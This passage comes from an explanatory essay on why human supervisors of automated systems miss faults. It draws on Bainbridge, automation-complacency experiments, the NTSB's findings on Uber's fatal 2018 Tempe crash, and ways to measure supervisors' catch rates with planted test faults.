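The operator may also know too little about the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over after an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. If so, a plant's catch rate could fall as its veterans retire, even if the automation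 stays the same.

Even a highly motivated person starts to miss things after watching a display for about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose deposits build up in a reactor's cooling system, and the controller opens the cooling valve a little further each week. The temperature stays on target, so the operator has no reason to override anything until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb.

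Bainbridge drew on other people's research and did not measure how fast operators lose their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies much the same argument to AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

### Experiments on complacency

*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people used a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They also had to spot any that the routine missed.

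For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The problem therefore seems to depend on having other work to do. A supervisor whose only job is to watch one forklift may stay alert, but most supervisors also answer the radio, handle assistance requests and watch other machines.

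Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also examined *automation bias*, in which people overlook a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Telling supervisors to pay attention is therefore unlikely to be enough.

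In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, several participants said they checked later tasks more carefully after encountering or learning of a failure. They checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when the agent had written too much code to inspect. The study concerned software, but a supervisor could similarly get into the habit of approving a forklift's proposed routes, and a long run of good routes would give them no reason to break that habit.

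### Too many machines, too little time

Giving supervisors more machines to watch can lower the override rate even if every supervisor stays alert. Suppose a controller looks at each truck's screen for four seconds in turn, and a dangerous situation is visible for six seconds. With five trucks, she returns to each screen every 20 seconds and has a 50% chance of seeing the danger. With 25 trucks, she returns every 100 seconds and has a 10% chance. Overrides per truck-hour would fall by 80%, although the trucks drive as before.

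A heavier workload can also increase overrides. Bainbridge quotes an earlier finding that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light, but stepped in much more often when loads were heavy. People can step in only if they can still see what needs correcting, and the controller with 25 trucks often can't.

Some failures develop too fast for anyone to override the system, so they produce few overrides however common they are. Bainbridge argued that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that take only a few seconds and give no warning, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

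### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
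| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds that it can no longer steer round her and starts a one-second delay |
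| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system begins a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

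Uber added the delay deliberately because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the system delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began.

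The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and it covered about 19 metres during the delay. From 43 mph, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit. The system was designed not to brake hard when doing so could not prevent a collision, even though hard braking would have reduced the impact. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking in these situations increased the risk.

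The car also had automatic emergency braking, fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, which might have helped but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. This was in effect an authorised bypass. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test with a dummy also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

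Uber was therefore relying on the operator. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first lap, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and nothing happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

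The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show is more deliberate than letting one's attention drift, but a company can expect some people to do it when a car seems to drive well without them.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said a new tablet had made it simpler to record events and the change allowed it to run more cars. It had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had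 received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### What a takeover count could have shown

The log of the operator's last trip looked reassuring. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system requested assistance by alerting her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and soon switched the system back on. The log then contained no operator override until she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, so a simple count of overrides would not have risen until then.

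A longer record might have been more useful. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total. If other operators took over once every ten laps on average, she would be expected to take over about seven times in her 73 laps, and a count of zero would be a good reason to watch her recordings. The NTSB report does not give takeover counts, so it is unclear whether hers was unusual. The comparison would also fail if most of her colleagues were equally inattentive.

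The reasons for takeovers might have revealed the weakness in the software. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. If they often took over when this happened, a count of takeovers by reason could have shown engineers how much the car depended on them. But no takeover count could have shown, as the camera did, where the operator was looking during the 19 minutes when she did not take over.

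### When the rate becomes a target

A company that tracks its override rate may be tempted to set a target for it, as Figure did with its goal of zero interventions per shift at BMW. Engineers can meet such a target by improving the machine, but managers can meet it more quickly and cheaply by discouraging overrides or renaming them. Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

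Even a modest bonus can change a supervisor's decision. In the earlier example, an unnecessary stop cost €10 and a collision cost €990, so she should stop a forklift whenever the probability of a collision was above 1%. Suppose her next override will also cost her a €500 bonus, whether or not it was necessary. If she weighs the bonus equally with the company's losses, she should now wait until the probability is above 51%. A target of zero overrides is especially risky because the first override of the period misses it.

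Managers can also lower the override rate without offering a bonus, just by being present. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were there, though she cited it to show how much operators value their skills.

The case for targets is that they give engineers a reason and a budget to remove the causes of overrides. Real improvements lower the rate. Alibaba's packers switched boxes less often after the company changed its algorithm to suit them, and Figure says the interventions it logged helped shape its next robot. Without a target, a company might tolerate the same fault for years because supervisors always catch it.

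There is a good argument for giving targets for reducing overrides to engineers, who can change the machine, but not to supervisors, who can only change how often they stop it. The engineers could aim to halve the overrides from one cause that reviewers have confirmed, as counted by someone outside the team. The company could also require a minimum catch rate, so that nobody could meet the target by persuading supervisors to hold back.

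### Checking whether people can still intervene

To measure a catch rate, a company needs dangerous situations that it knows about independently of its supervisors. It can create them by planting test faults, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray scans. A warehouse could show a supervisor a simulated forklift heading towards a simulated picker and record whether she pressed stop, while the real forklifts kept their own protection. The display would have to return to the live picture immediately if a real problem arose.

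Forty such tests would be enough to distinguish the two explanations in the opening example. If supervisors caught 36 of the faults, their catch rate would be 90% (95% confidence interval 76% to 97%). If they caught 12, it would be 30% (17% to 47%). Dividing three overrides per thousand hours by the catch rate gives an estimate of 3.3 dangerous situations per thousand hours in the first case and ten in the second. These estimates are valid only if the planted faults are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

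Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company might avoid this loss of trust by telling supervisors immediately after each test that the fault was planted. In the 1993 experiment, people detected failures better when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests that occasional failures could also keep them alert. However, the experiment varied the automation's actual reliability, so it supports planting faults only indirectly. If the tests do keep people alert, the catch rate may fall when the tests stop, so a company should continue them.

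Takeover drills test whether people still have the skill to act. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses to particular failures. She did not compare plants that followed this advice with plants that did not.

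A drill that operators expect can show that they know how to take over, but not that they will be watching when they need to. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed Uber's training programme and later refresher classes. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, and they practised on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor in the crash.

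Response times need the same caution. The operator's three-second response measured how quickly she acted after hearing the alert, not how long she would take to notice a mistake that triggered no alert. Companies should therefore time responses from the moment a hazard becomes visible, and compare the slowest ones with the time available. If a forklift's path leaves four seconds to react and one response in ten takes six, those responses come too late even if the median is two seconds.

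Reviewers could also measure the catch rate using near misses found without the supervisors' help. They could watch a random sample of ordinary footage, or replay envelope interventions and check whether the supervisor had time to act first. If they find 20 real hazards that a supervisor could have seen, and someone stepped in for only six, the catch rate is 30%. Collision records are a poor substitute. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

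Companies can also monitor operators' attention directly. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB said that the second operator and the cameras began to address the problem, but did not report how much they improved hazard detection. Cameras can show whether an operator is looking at the road, but not whether she understands what the car is about to do.

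Finally, people who stop a machine need protection from blame, even when the stop proves unnecessary. The main reason is that an accident is so much worse than an unnecessary stop that many unnecessary stops are worth accepting. The Tempe crash is not evidence for or against such protection, because the report gives no sign that the operator noticed the danger earlier and held back. If unnecessary stops disappear from the log and only narrow escapes remain, the supervisors may have become very good at judging danger, or they may be waiting too long.
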